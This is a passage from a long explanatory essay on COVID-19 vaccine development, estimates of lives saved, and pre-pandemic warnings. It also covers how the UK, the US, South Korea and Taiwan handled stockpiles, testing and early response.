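Vaccine trials slow down when a country controls its outbreak, because fewer participants are exposed to the virus. British infections fell so far in the early summer that Adrian Hill, one of the developers of the Oxford vaccine, put the chance of getting no result at 50%. The team extended its trials to Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading.

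### A carrier virus and an old method

Oxford's vaccine uses ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee cold virus that scientists altered so it can't multiply in people. It carries the gene for the spike protein into cells, which then make the protein. As with mRNA vaccines, developers can change the gene and keep the rest of the vaccine.

In early 2020 the Oxford group was already working on a ChAdOx1 vaccine against MERS. One of its scientists told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the British health department first funded the work, through the UK Vaccine Network, and CEPI funded it later. Competitive grants paid for all the group's staff and research. The MERS vaccine had been tested in 24 volunteers in 2018, so the researchers had some evidence about the dose and side effects of a very similar vaccine.

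Another Oxford scientist told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry how the work on COVID-19 began. On 25 January 2020 Jeremy Farrar asked him for advice on testing a vaccine under development in the US. By the next day Sarah Gilbert, who was working on Oxford's own vaccine, had joined the conversation. Over the next month they wrote a funding proposal and planned human trials while laboratory work continued. Oxford injected its first volunteer on 23 April.

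The main Chinese vaccines used a much older technique. Sinopharm and Sinovac grew the coronavirus in cells, killed it with a chemical and mixed it with an aluminium salt to strengthen the immune response. The technique requires live virus and highly secure factories, but regulators have decades of experience with such vaccines. Sinovac had already tested an inactivated SARS vaccine in people in 2004.

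The table compares these vaccines with Moderna's, using published trial reports and regulators' announcements. It lists each vaccine's first authorisation in any country after Phase III results were available, so it leaves out China's emergency approval in July.

| Vaccine | Method | First volunteer | Phase III begins | Authorisation with Phase III results | Efficacy against symptomatic disease |
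|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | 16 March | 27 July | 18 December, US | 94% |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | 23 April | 28 May (combined with Phase II) | 30 December, UK | 70% |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | Inactivated virus | 29 April | 16 July | 9 December, United Arab Emirates | 78% |
| Sinovac | Inactivated virus | 16 April | 21 July | 11 January 2021, Indonesia | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |

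Moderna began human trials about a month before the others but had lost that lead by July. Sinopharm started Phase III eleven days before Moderna and was authorised nine days earlier. Sinopharm's authorisation came from the Emirati regulator, which published much less of its evidence than the American one did, so the two authorisations are not equivalent. But the Chinese companies did run real Phase III trials on this schedule. An old method was roughly as fast as mRNA when it had enough money and there were plenty of infections.

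The efficacy figures are harder to compare. Sinovac's Brazilian trial enrolled health workers, who were heavily exposed, and counted very mild cases, which vaccines are worse at preventing. Oxford's 70% is an average of 62% in people who received two standard doses and 90% in a smaller group who received a half dose first. The half dose resulted from a difference in how the team measured doses.

### What mRNA added

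Without mRNA, the UK would have authorised its first vaccine on 30 December 2020 instead of 2 December. The US would have waited until 27 February 2021, when it authorised Johnson & Johnson's, eleven weeks after Pfizer–BioNTech's. The US delay could have been shorter, because American regulators might have been more willing to accept foreign trial data for Oxford's vaccine if they had no alternative. mRNA therefore brought the first vaccines forward by between a few weeks and a few months, during a winter when thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every day.

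The larger gain was in quality. McMenamin and colleagues (2022) compared Pfizer–BioNTech's and Sinovac's vaccines in Hong Kong, which had offered both before a huge Omicron wave. Among people aged 60 and over, two doses of Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine prevented 89% of severe or fatal cases and two doses of Sinovac's prevented 70%, so people with two doses of Sinovac's had nearly three times the remaining risk. After a third dose of either vaccine, protection was about 98%. People had chosen their own vaccine, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits with the trials.

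Carrier-virus vaccines had a different weakness. In 2021 doctors found that the Oxford–AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines could cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. Many countries restricted them to older people or stopped using them, and lost little by doing so because they had mRNA vaccines to use instead.

The two-proline design, which stabilises the spike in its prefusion shape, made vaccines better, but a useful vaccine was possible without it. Oxford's vaccine did not stabilise the spike this way, yet Airfinity, a British health data company, estimated in 2022 that it saved 6.3 million lives in its first year of use, compared with 5.9 million for Pfizer–BioNTech's. Oxford's vaccine was also cheap and could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, while Pfizer–BioNTech's at first needed storage at about −70°C.

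This suggests that mRNA research deserves less credit than it usually gets for the speed of vaccine development in 2020, and more for the protection people received. Earlier research as a whole still mattered to the speed, because Oxford and the Chinese companies also started with existing methods.

### The UK inquiry's findings on vaccines

Hallett, introducing her *Module 4 Report* (2026) on vaccines and drugs, attributes the success to decades of global research, including work on mRNA vaccines, which many scientists had conceived as cancer treatments, and to British clinical research and existing networks such as the UK Vaccine Network. She also credits decisions made in 2020, such as setting up temporary taskforces, funding work "at risk" before results were known and changing how the regulator worked. The NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, part of the programme she praises, highlights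 her finding that Oxford set up its trial within three months of receiving the genome because the MERS work had laid the basis.

The Vaccine Taskforce, which chose and bought vaccines for the UK, expected many of its candidates to fail. Its head, Kate Bingham, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she had warned the Prime Minister that the chances of success were small, though she thought he was right to try. Her team started with about 200 candidates, and another member told the inquiry that the team chose different types of vaccine so that they would not all share the same risks of failure.

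Hallett does not rank these causes, and ranking them from one country's experience would be hard. The US and China developed vaccines on much the same schedule without a UK Vaccine Network. All three countries had a vaccine method ready to adapt and a government prepared to lose money.

The UK's main gap was in manufacturing. Alexandra Jones, a senior civil servant, agreed in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the country had a strong research base but limited vaccine manufacturing and no capacity to make mRNA vaccines. It also had little capacity to put finished vaccine into vials. The government had committed £65 million to a Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in 2018, about two years before the pandemic, but that was not enough time to finish building it.

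Hallett recommends a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee how ready the UK is to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs. The Prime Minister's statement on the report, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), also lists manufacturing among the areas that need more work. Families bereaved by the pandemic had argued in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the country relied too much on vaccines and too little on drugs, which would have been catastrophic if a vaccine had proved harder to make. Hallett partly agrees, warning that vaccines may not work against every pathogen and that an effective one can take years to develop. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that the British RECOVERY trial showed to be effective, had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021, when the vaccine programme was only a few months old.

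### How many lives the vaccines saved

Nobody can observe a world in which the pandemic continued without vaccines, so every estimate depends on a model of one. The results differ enormously:

| Estimate | Place and period | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues (2022), from reported deaths | 185 countries and territories, December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million |
| Watson and colleagues (2022), from excess deaths | The same | 19.8 million |
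| Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) | World, 2020 to 2024 | 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) |
| Study cited by Hallett | England and Scotland, up to March 2023 | About 475,000 |

Watson and colleagues adjusted a model of how the virus spreads until it reproduced the deaths in each country, then ran it again without vaccines. Their higher figure uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the time of year, because many countries did not record a large share of their COVID-19 deaths.

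John Ioannidis and his colleagues, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, used a simpler calculation without a simulated epidemic. In essence, the number of deaths prevented is

N × a × f × e

where N is the number of people vaccinated, a is the share of them who would have caught the virus, f is the share of those infected who would have died without a vaccine, and e is the share of those deaths that vaccination prevents. They made this calculation for separate age groups and periods. Because the terms multiply, modest disagreements quickly become large ones. Someone who halves a, f and e gets an answer eight times smaller, which is about the gap between 2.5 million and 19.8 million.

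The gap between the two estimates is even wider over the same period. Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 57% of the lives saved to the time after Omicron appeared, just before the year studied by Watson and colleagues ended. That leaves about 1.1 million lives saved in the earlier period, compared with Watson and colleagues' 14.4 or 19.8 million.

One difference is that Watson and colleagues count people protected indirectly because vaccination slowed the spread of the virus. But they estimate that 79% of the lives saved came from direct protection, so this explains only a small part of the gap. The assumptions about fatality rates and how many people would have been infected matter more. Ioannidis has long argued for lower fatality rates than most epidemiologists use. Watson and colleagues, meanwhile, assume that without vaccines the virus would have spread widely while people and governments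 took no extra precautions. In reality, people would have stayed at home more as deaths rose, and governments would have brought back restrictions. These precautions would have prevented some of the deaths in the model, but they would also have caused harm that neither study counts.

National figures give some reason to think that 2.5 million is too low. If the study Hallett cites is right, England and Scotland account for nearly a fifth of that total with less than 1% of the world's population. Lalani and colleagues cite another estimate of 1.1 million deaths prevented in the US in the first year alone. Together, these estimates would leave under a million for the rest of the world. These countries have relatively old populations and received many doses early, which explains some of the imbalance but surely not all of it. The national estimates could also be too high, since they too depend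 on estimating how many people would have died without vaccines. The true total seems likely to lie between the estimates of the two global studies, and even the bottom of Ioannidis and colleagues' range is 1.4 million lives saved.

### The case against praising mRNA in hindsight

Tracing the vaccines of 2020 back to earlier mRNA research makes that research look like a wise investment, but it leaves out the research that didn't succeed. The roughly $15 billion spent on HIV vaccine research over the same decades produced no vaccine. Someone choosing between the two fields in 2005 would have had good reason to choose HIV, which was killing around two million people a year.

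Informed people still doubted mRNA well into 2020. In May, Philipp Rosenbaum, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, told Clinical Trials Arena that launching any coronavirus vaccine that year was "very optimistic" and that mRNA vaccines had yet to be proven in people. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning was sound, since CureVac's mRNA vaccine had disappointing results the following year.

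Defenders of the research can accept this and reply that funders should be judged on everything they paid for, including the failures. If each of six vaccine candidates independently has a one-in-five chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. If all six depend on the same untested idea and succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 20%. A funder with six different candidates should expect most of them to fail, and it would be a mistake to call those failures waste. The Vaccine Taskforce reasoned this way in 2020, and the same reasoning applies to research.

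Adding all the HIV research to the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues counted makes the cost of preparation about 45 times higher. That total is still less than half of what the US government spent on mRNA vaccines between January 2020 and March 2022.

Spending on HIV vaccine research also helped with COVID-19, even though it has not produced an HIV vaccine. Harris (2022), in *The repeated setbacks of HIV vaccine development laid the groundwork for SARS-CoV-2*, argues that the failures taught scientists much of what they used in 2020. For example, in 2007 Merck stopped a trial of an HIV vaccine that used a common human cold virus as its carrier. Some vaccinated men who already had antibodies to the cold virus seemed more likely to catch HIV, which gave vaccine developers a strong reason to prefer carrier viruses that few people had been exposed to. For their COVID-19 vaccines, Johnson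 & Johnson used a rare human cold virus called Ad26, which researchers had developed through HIV vaccine studies, and Oxford used a cold virus from chimpanzees. HIV researchers had also used proline to stabilise HIV's surface protein years before others did the same for MERS.

AVAC's *Can Unprecedented Success in COVID Vaccine Development Boost Prospects for an HIV Vaccine?* adds that HIV networks supplied clinical trial sites and community organisers who helped enrol volunteers in the large COVID-19 trials. AVAC campaigns for HIV prevention and has an interest in showing that money for HIV research was well spent, but the American network that ran HIV vaccine trials did help run Moderna's Phase III trial.

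MIT News reports that Harris also traced the technology in nearly 90% of the COVID-19 vaccines that reached clinical trials to prototypes in HIV vaccine trials. This doesn't show that the technology would have been missing in 2020 without those trials. HIV researchers have tried almost every way of making a vaccine, so almost any new vaccine will resemble something they tried. Carrier viruses also came from work on gene therapy, and mRNA research had other sponsors.

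The British government still funds this kind of portfolio. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *£33.2m to protect public from future epidemics and pandemics* announced eight vaccine projects against diseases including Ebola, Marburg, plague and Lassa fever, under the programme that had supported Oxford's vaccine. Most of these projects may never produce an urgently needed vaccine, but that alone would not make them a bad investment.

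Funding many approaches at once does not guarantee a vaccine, however. The coronavirus was a fairly easy target because most people's immune systems clear it, while HIV mutates rapidly and almost nobody's body gets rid of it. Funders backed many different approaches to an HIV vaccine for more than thirty years, and all of them failed. If the coronavirus had been as difficult a target as HIV, the same research, funding and overlapping trials would probably not have produced a vaccine.

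## What the warnings before and during early 2020 said, and how precise they were

Governments could not be sure of getting a vaccine in time, so they also needed other defences, which experts had for years been telling them to build. People often say that governments ignored these warnings, but how fair that is depends partly on how useful the warnings were. A finance minister deciding what to buy would have wanted to know what kind of disease to expect, how likely it was within a given period, and what would help.

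### Which disease to expect

In November 2008, the US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, came close to predicting the COVID-19 pandemic. One page of its report on the world in 2025 described a new respiratory illness that spreads easily between people. The Council thought it would probably begin in a crowded area where people live near animals, as in many parts of China and south-east Asia. Poor monitoring would delay its discovery. Travellers with mild or no symptoms would carry it to other continents, and new waves would come every few months.

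The Council thought avian influenza was a likely cause, but it also named the SARS coronavirus. Its worst case was tens of millions of deaths in the US, far more than the little over a million people COVID-19 has killed there. The Council gave no probability and recommended nothing. It did not intend the report as a prediction, according to the report's introduction, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Global Trends 2025* (2008).

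Bill Gates gave the best-known warning in March 2015, in a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver during the West African Ebola epidemic. According to a transcript by Rev, he said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it was most likely to be "a highly infectious virus rather than a war". This statement compares two possible causes of a disaster but gives no probability for the disaster itself. WGBH (2015) reported that Gates wanted governments to prepare for epidemics as they do for war, with training, drills and exercises. He spoke of a virus in general, but Fortune (2015) described the talk as a plea to prepare for a flu epidemic.

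WHO was more specific. After Ebola, its member states asked it to speed up research on dangerous diseases that lacked good vaccines or drugs, and it began to publish a list of priorities. The first list, from December 2015, included one entry for MERS and SARS and another for "a new disease", according to *Emerging and Neglected Infectious Diseases*.

WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* describes how experts scored 13 diseases against 39 statements on topics such as how they spread and how severe they are. MERS and SARS ranked in the top group, along with Ebola, Marburg and Zika. The experts disagreed strongly about whether the ability to spread between people should be a separate, heavily weighted criterion. This question proved important because COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of patients than SARS or MERS but has done far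 more harm by spreading more easily.

The 2017 list included MERS and "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", such as SARS. A year later the experts decided to name specific diseases instead of families. WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) therefore lists MERS and SARS as the only coronavirus diseases, and puts other dangerous coronaviruses among the diseases to watch. The virus that causes COVID-19 is a new relative of the SARS virus, so the 2017 wording described it better.

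But the 2018 list also added Disease X, a name for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. It was added to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases, including unknown ones. CNN's *World Health Organization gets ready for 'Disease X'* (2018) explained the idea to the public that March.

Disease X addressed a weakness of such lists, experts' tendency to prepare for whatever happened last. *Consequences of Pathogen Lists* notes that in 2013 the world was watching MERS and a strain of avian influenza, and was then surprised by Ebola. By 2017 WHO's experts were worried that memories of Ebola had raised the disease's score.

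Neither list is a forecast. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* states that its list does not show the most likely causes of the next epidemic. WHO left out influenza because it already had large research programmes, even though many experts considered it the most likely cause of a pandemic.

The last major warning came in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. WHO and the World Bank had set up the board, an independent group of 15 politicians, officials and experts, in 2018.

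The Board based its estimate on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The same share in 2019 would have been more than 200 million people, so the Board must have assumed a less deadly virus or better care to reach its lower figure. The Board used influenza as its main example but did not limit the warning to it.

| Warning | Disease expected | Probability or date | Action requested |
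|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | New respiratory illness, perhaps avian influenza or SARS | No probability; by 2025 | None |
| Bill Gates, 2015 | A highly infectious virus | No probability; "the next few decades" | Training, drills and exercises |
| WHO, 2017 | MERS, SARS and similar coronaviruses, among nine entries | None | Research on vaccines, drugs and tests |
| WHO, 2018 | MERS, SARS and Disease X, among eight entries | None | Faster research, better tests, and treatments for whole families of pathogens where possible |
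| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | Deadly respiratory pathogen, such as influenza | No probability or date | Seven actions by governments, donors and the UN |

### No probabilities and few specific purchases

None of these warnings gave the probability of a pandemic. At the launch of the Board's report, the head of WHO said that the next influenza pandemic was "simply a matter of when, not whether" (*Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, WHO, 2019). He was almost certainly right, but the statement doesn't help much in setting a budget, because it would be just as true if the next pandemic were sixty years away.

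The experts could have offered a rough figure from history. Four influenza pandemics began in about a hundred years, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Only the 1918 pandemic killed people on the scale the Board described, and one such event in a century suggests about 10% per decade. These estimates rest on very few events and leave out coronaviruses, but a minister could have compared them with the odds of other disasters, and critics could have disputed them.

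The Board's requests were also mostly general. It wanted heads of government to "commit and invest" and donors to ensure "adequate investment" in vaccines and drugs. It would be hard to tell whether anyone had complied with either request. A few requests were easier to check. The Board asked for $100 million a year for WHO's emergency fund and at least two UN-wide exercises, and cited estimates that most countries needed to spend $1 to $2 per person per year.

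The Board's long-term goal was for factories in many places to start making a vaccine within days of receiving a new genetic sequence, and for regulators to approve it within weeks. This was close to what mRNA later made possible. Most of the Board's first targets were due in September 2020, six months into the pandemic.

Some funders did respond to general requests by paying for specific work. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* describes how CEPI used WHO's list to choose named diseases, such as MERS, and separately funded platform technologies for Disease X.

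### The false alarms of 1976 and 2009

Officials had some reason to discount warnings about pandemics. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The virus never spread widely outside the base, but the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

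In 2009 a different swine influenza virus, H1N1, did cause a pandemic, but it was much milder than many experts had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about six million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO and national governments for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. An official who remembered both episodes could reasonably have concluded that experts exaggerate and that following their advice has medical and political risks.

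The reply is that a mild outcome doesn't refute a probability. If experts say that a new virus has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, there should be no disaster nine times out of ten. Suppose an official is undecided between two views, that experts' alarms come true 10% of the time and that they come true 1% of the time. A false alarm has a probability of 0.90 on the first view and 0.99 on the second. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence in the first view should fall from 50% to

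0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

After a second false alarm it should still be about 45%. Two mild outcomes are very weak evidence that the experts were exaggerating.

This defence works only for experts who made it clear that the chance was small. Suppose the official understood them to mean 90%, and thought the true chance was equally likely to be 90% or 10%. One false alarm should then reduce the official's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 10%. Experts who don't give a number leave their audience to guess one, and if the audience guesses too high, they lose more trust than they deserve to.

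The US could also have responded better to the 1976 warning by manufacturing the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread beyond Fort Dix. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to recommend this approach. It would have required much of the same spending, but nobody would have developed Guillain–Barré syndrome from a vaccine they didn't need.

### What governments did fund

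The United States acted on warnings about influenza, so it is too strong to say they were ignored. In November 2005, as H5N1 avian influenza spread among birds, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following months, and much of it went to vaccines, factories to make them and antiviral drugs.

Other countries spent money on influenza too. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported that manufacturers had increased their capacity to an estimated 6.4 billion doses of influenza vaccine, and that WHO's influenza network had grown to 151 laboratories in 115 countries. The laboratories also helped identify other viruses, such as MERS. But the Board found "very little progress" on vaccines and drugs for other respiratory pathogens. CEPI, which did work on some of them, had raised $750 million by June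 2019, about an eighth of what Congress had provided for influenza.

The word "ignored" fits general preparedness better. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out what theirs would cost, but none had fully funded its plan. The G7 group of rich countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build their basic capacities, but its members never monitored whether they had kept the promise. Only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, required.

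Governments seem to have been more willing to pay when a warning named a disease and there was a product to buy. Influenza also had an established vaccine industry with customers every winter, which may be part of the explanation. Still, a country that spent billions on influenza had acted on part of what the experts said.

### The lost month in the UK

The immediate warnings of January 2020 did not have the same problem, since they concerned a particular virus that was already spreading.

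The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report*, published on 20 November 2025, summarises the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". Hallett, the inquiry's chair, finds that the warning signs were there, and that the governments should have moved faster, once scientists knew that the virus had left China and that China had many more serious cases than it was officially reporting. She calls February 2020 "a lost month", as the Independent Panel had done for the world as a whole.

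According to The Doctor, a magazine for British doctors, Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, although the virus had already spread to Italy. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) adds that government activity slowed during the half-term school holiday.

Hallett attributes the delay partly to misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared. A reputation for being prepared can leave a country less time to respond, because ministers who think they are ready need more alarming news before they act.

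The UK went into lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after WHO declared an emergency. The inquiry concluded from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half of the total. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) dates that wave up to 1 July 2020. Infections were doubling every three or four days in mid-March, so they could grow about fourfold in a week.

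The exact number is uncertain because the effect of an earlier legal order on people's behaviour has to be estimated. Many had already begun to stay at home after the government advised them to on 16 March, a week before the lockdown. But with infections growing at that rate, a week's delay very probably did harm.

A lack of lead time does not explain this failure, because a government can ban gatherings or close schools within days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) also reports Hallett's conclusion that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do.

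Ministers had some excuse. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Hallett accepts they worked under extreme pressure, lacked data at first and often had no good option. If the virus had died out, as swine flu did in 1976, people might now remember an early lockdown as a costly panic. That possibility is a good reason to hesitate over a lockdown in early February, but a much weaker reason not to expand testing or check supplies of protective equipment, which would have cost relatively little if the danger had passed.

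### Taiwan's earlier response

Taiwan's government acted on the first public notice from Wuhan the day it was issued, 31 December 2019, by starting to board flights from the city and check passengers for symptoms. Two Taiwanese experts visited Wuhan in mid-January. The government opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it confirmed its first case, and banned the export of masks on 24 January. Taiwan had no national lockdown in 2020 and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 that year, while the UK, with about three times as many people, recorded more than 70,000.

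Taiwan is not a member of WHO, so it had no obvious advantage in official information, but it worked harder to find out what was happening. SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003, and the government set up its command centre system afterwards. The UK had only four probable cases of SARS and no deaths.

The UK could not have got the same result just by acting on the same dates as Taiwan. Most of the UK's early infections came from Spain, France and Italy, so checks on passengers from Wuhan would have missed them. Taiwan also had staff and systems ready to trace contacts and enforce quarantine, which a country can't build in a few weeks. Taiwan did have large outbreaks in 2022, but by then most of its people had received a vaccine.

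## Stockpiles, testing capacity and trials kept ready

Taiwan's health officials already had equipment, trained staff and legal powers when the news from Wuhan arrived. This kind of capacity costs money every year, even when nothing happens, and it loses value if nobody maintains it. Before 2020 governments had paid for laboratories, research studies designed in advance and stockpiles of protective equipment, and the stockpiles did worst.

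### The American masks used in 2009

The US government created its national stockpile of emergency drugs and supplies in 1999. During the influenza pandemic of 2009, it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles. The stockpile's managers never replaced most of these masks. With a limited budget, they gave priority to treatments for anthrax and smallpox, which nobody else was likely to buy.

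In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and 30 million looser surgical masks. Officials estimated that health workers could need 3.5 billion N95s in a year of severe pandemic, or about 9.6 million a day. At that rate the stockpile's N95s would last thirty hours. Replacing the 85 million N95s would have added only nine days, so the failure to restock explains less of the shortage than people often think. The country also needed factories that could increase production quickly.

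*Historically Unprepared*, a 2022 report by Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, found that foreign suppliers made at least 80% of the United States' surgical masks, gowns and gloves. It also found that the federal government signed no large contracts for protective equipment until 21 March 2020, despite direct warnings from American manufacturers. The government then ordered 598 million N95s from five companies, but less than 2% of them arrived in May. One of the health department's two emergency funds, which might have paid for earlier orders, had received no new money since 1999.

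The government also sent the masks to the wrong places because it distributed them by population. In March, New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95s it asked for, while Wyoming received more than ten times as many as it requested. Officials decided to start allocating supplies by need on 19 April, the same day the government shipped the last of the stockpiled equipment it held for the states.

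### The UK's influenza store

After the 2009 pandemic, British officials set up a stockpile designed for influenza. They meant it to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one wave, and intended it only for hospitals to use with patients who had symptoms. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), which covers the buying and distribution of medical equipment, finds that this design made the stockpile too small and partly unsuitable. The first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, and people without symptoms spread the virus. Care homes also needed protective equipment, but the planners had expected them to buy their own.

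Much of what the store did hold had expired. Most protective equipment has a shelf life of five years. Of the 3.8 million masks in England's share in January 2020, officials expected only 1.3 million, or 34%, to be usable by April. Wales had no in-date FFP3 masks, the most protective disposable type. In October 2019 England had less than a quarter of the aprons and gloves it was supposed to have. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, learned the details only when he asked in February 2020.

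The stockpile had no gowns outside Northern Ireland. An advisory committee recommended buying 20 million in June 2019, the board responsible discussed the idea in October, and officials began the purchase in February 2020. The first gowns arrived later that month, so deciding took nearly all of the eight months between the recommendation and the first delivery. Hallett found that buying something for the stockpile typically took 12 months in normal times, longer than the four to six months' delay that WHO warned of during the worldwide rush to buy masks.

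Even usable stock was slow to reach hospitals. England kept it all in one warehouse at Haydock in Merseyside, which the NHS official sent to investigate called "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to retrieve whole pallets, move them to distribution centres and split them into packages. Nobody had planned deliveries to care homes or GP surgeries, and the system eventually had to serve about 58,000 locations with the army's help. A stockpile cuts the wait to a few days only if deliveries have also been planned.

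The planners backed up the stockpile with "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers promised to deliver more equipment in an emergency. This looked cheaper than a bigger stockpile, and officials checked every six months that the suppliers were ready. But when the government activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, the suppliers could not deliver. Such contracts make sense for a local emergency, but in a pandemic every country tries to buy from the same factories, most of them in China. By 19 March, government analysts expected England to run out of aprons and some types of mask within two weeks.

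The health department's most senior civil servant told the inquiry that the country never ran out of protective equipment, although some places ran short. But buying it in an emergency was very expensive. The UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Much of that loss appears in the health department's accounts for 2020–21, when it wrote off £8.7 billion. Of this, £4.7 billion was lost because prices fell after the department bought at the peak. Most of the rest was spent on equipment that was defective, unsuitable for the NHS or more than was needed.

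Officials were also overwhelmed by offers from would-be suppliers and set up a "High Priority Lane" for some of them, which tended to favour companies with government connections. Hallett found favourable treatment but no corruption by ministers or officials, and she attributes the scheme to a lack of preparation.

### What South Korea changed after MERS

Because a country cannot stockpile tests for an unknown virus, it has to keep the means to make and use them quickly, such as laboratories, companies that know how to make tests, and rules that let them start work. South Korea built much of this after an outbreak of MERS in 2015. A traveller brought the virus back from the Middle East and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The virus infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38.

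The government made several changes:

1. In July 2015 parliament amended the infectious disease law. Investigators could now obtain an infected person's card payments, phone locations and security camera footage, and the government had to publish where patients had been.
2. In 2016 the government created an emergency procedure that let laboratories use a new test before it had full approval. Regulators first used it that August.
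3. The national disease control agency worked with hospital and commercial laboratories and checked the quality of their results, so that they could join in when an outbreak outgrew the public laboratories.
4. The agency also gained more investigators and a more senior director.

South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later officials met more than 20 companies, asked them to develop tests and promised fast approval. They authorised the first kit on 4 February, and about 50 hospital and commercial laboratories tested patients from 7 February. The country therefore had a working system when a large outbreak centred on a church came to light in the city of Daegu on 18 February.

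The United States had the same legal tool and used it on the same day. On 4 February its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. But this was the only authorised test in the country, and the kits the CDC sent to state laboratories were faulty. It took weeks to find the problem. Hospitals and companies that wanted to use their own tests needed separate permission until the FDA relaxed the rule on 29 February. So South Korea's advantage came less from its emergency law than from inviting private companies and laboratories to take part at the start.

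The table uses official counts for South Korea and the UK, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's figure for the CDC.

| | People tested by 29 February 2020 | Per million people | COVID-19 deaths recorded in 2020, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | More than 80,000 | More than 1,500 | About 18 |
| United Kingdom | About 10,500 | About 155 | About 1,100 |
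| United States | Fewer than 1,200 | Fewer than 4 | About 1,050 |

The UK had a good test in January but too few laboratories to run it. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) explains that Public Health England, the agency responsible, had built its system for small outbreaks. When its staff called testing "large scale", they meant a few hundred cases. Hancock told the inquiry that the agency had refused to use private laboratories. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, replied that mass testing had never been part of its plans. Both men had reputations to defend, but their accounts are consistent, since Hancock's department oversaw the agency and had not asked it for mass testing. After Exercise Alice, a rehearsal of a MERS outbreak in 2016, British officials were also supposed to write a paper on South Korea's response to MERS, but they had not completed it.

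On 12 March the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital. By 15 March the UK had tested about 40,000 people and South Korea about 270,000. The health department took over testing that month and created a new organisation, NHS Test and Trace, in May. The testing programme eventually cost more than £25 billion.

### What Taiwan changed after SARS

Taiwan relied much less on testing. By the end of April 2020 it had done about 60,000 tests, fewer per person than the UK. After SARS it had concentrated on finding infected travellers early and isolating them. In 2004 it revised its law on communicable diseases and opened a permanent national command centre. It designated hospitals in each region to take infectious patients and required stocks of protective equipment at several levels, from hospitals to the central government.

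On 20 January 2020 Taiwan's government reported that it had 44 million surgical masks, 1.9 million N95s and 1,100 isolation rooms for a population of under 24 million. Like the American stockpile, the masks would not have lasted long if everyone had needed them, but they gave factories time to increase production. Besides banning exports, Taiwan rationed sales from 6 February and paid for new production lines, which raised output from about two million masks a day to more than ten million within about two months.

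Taiwan also had a national health insurance system with electronic records. On 27 January officials linked these records to immigration data so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in an affected area. This took about a day because both databases already existed.

### Borders, geography and habits

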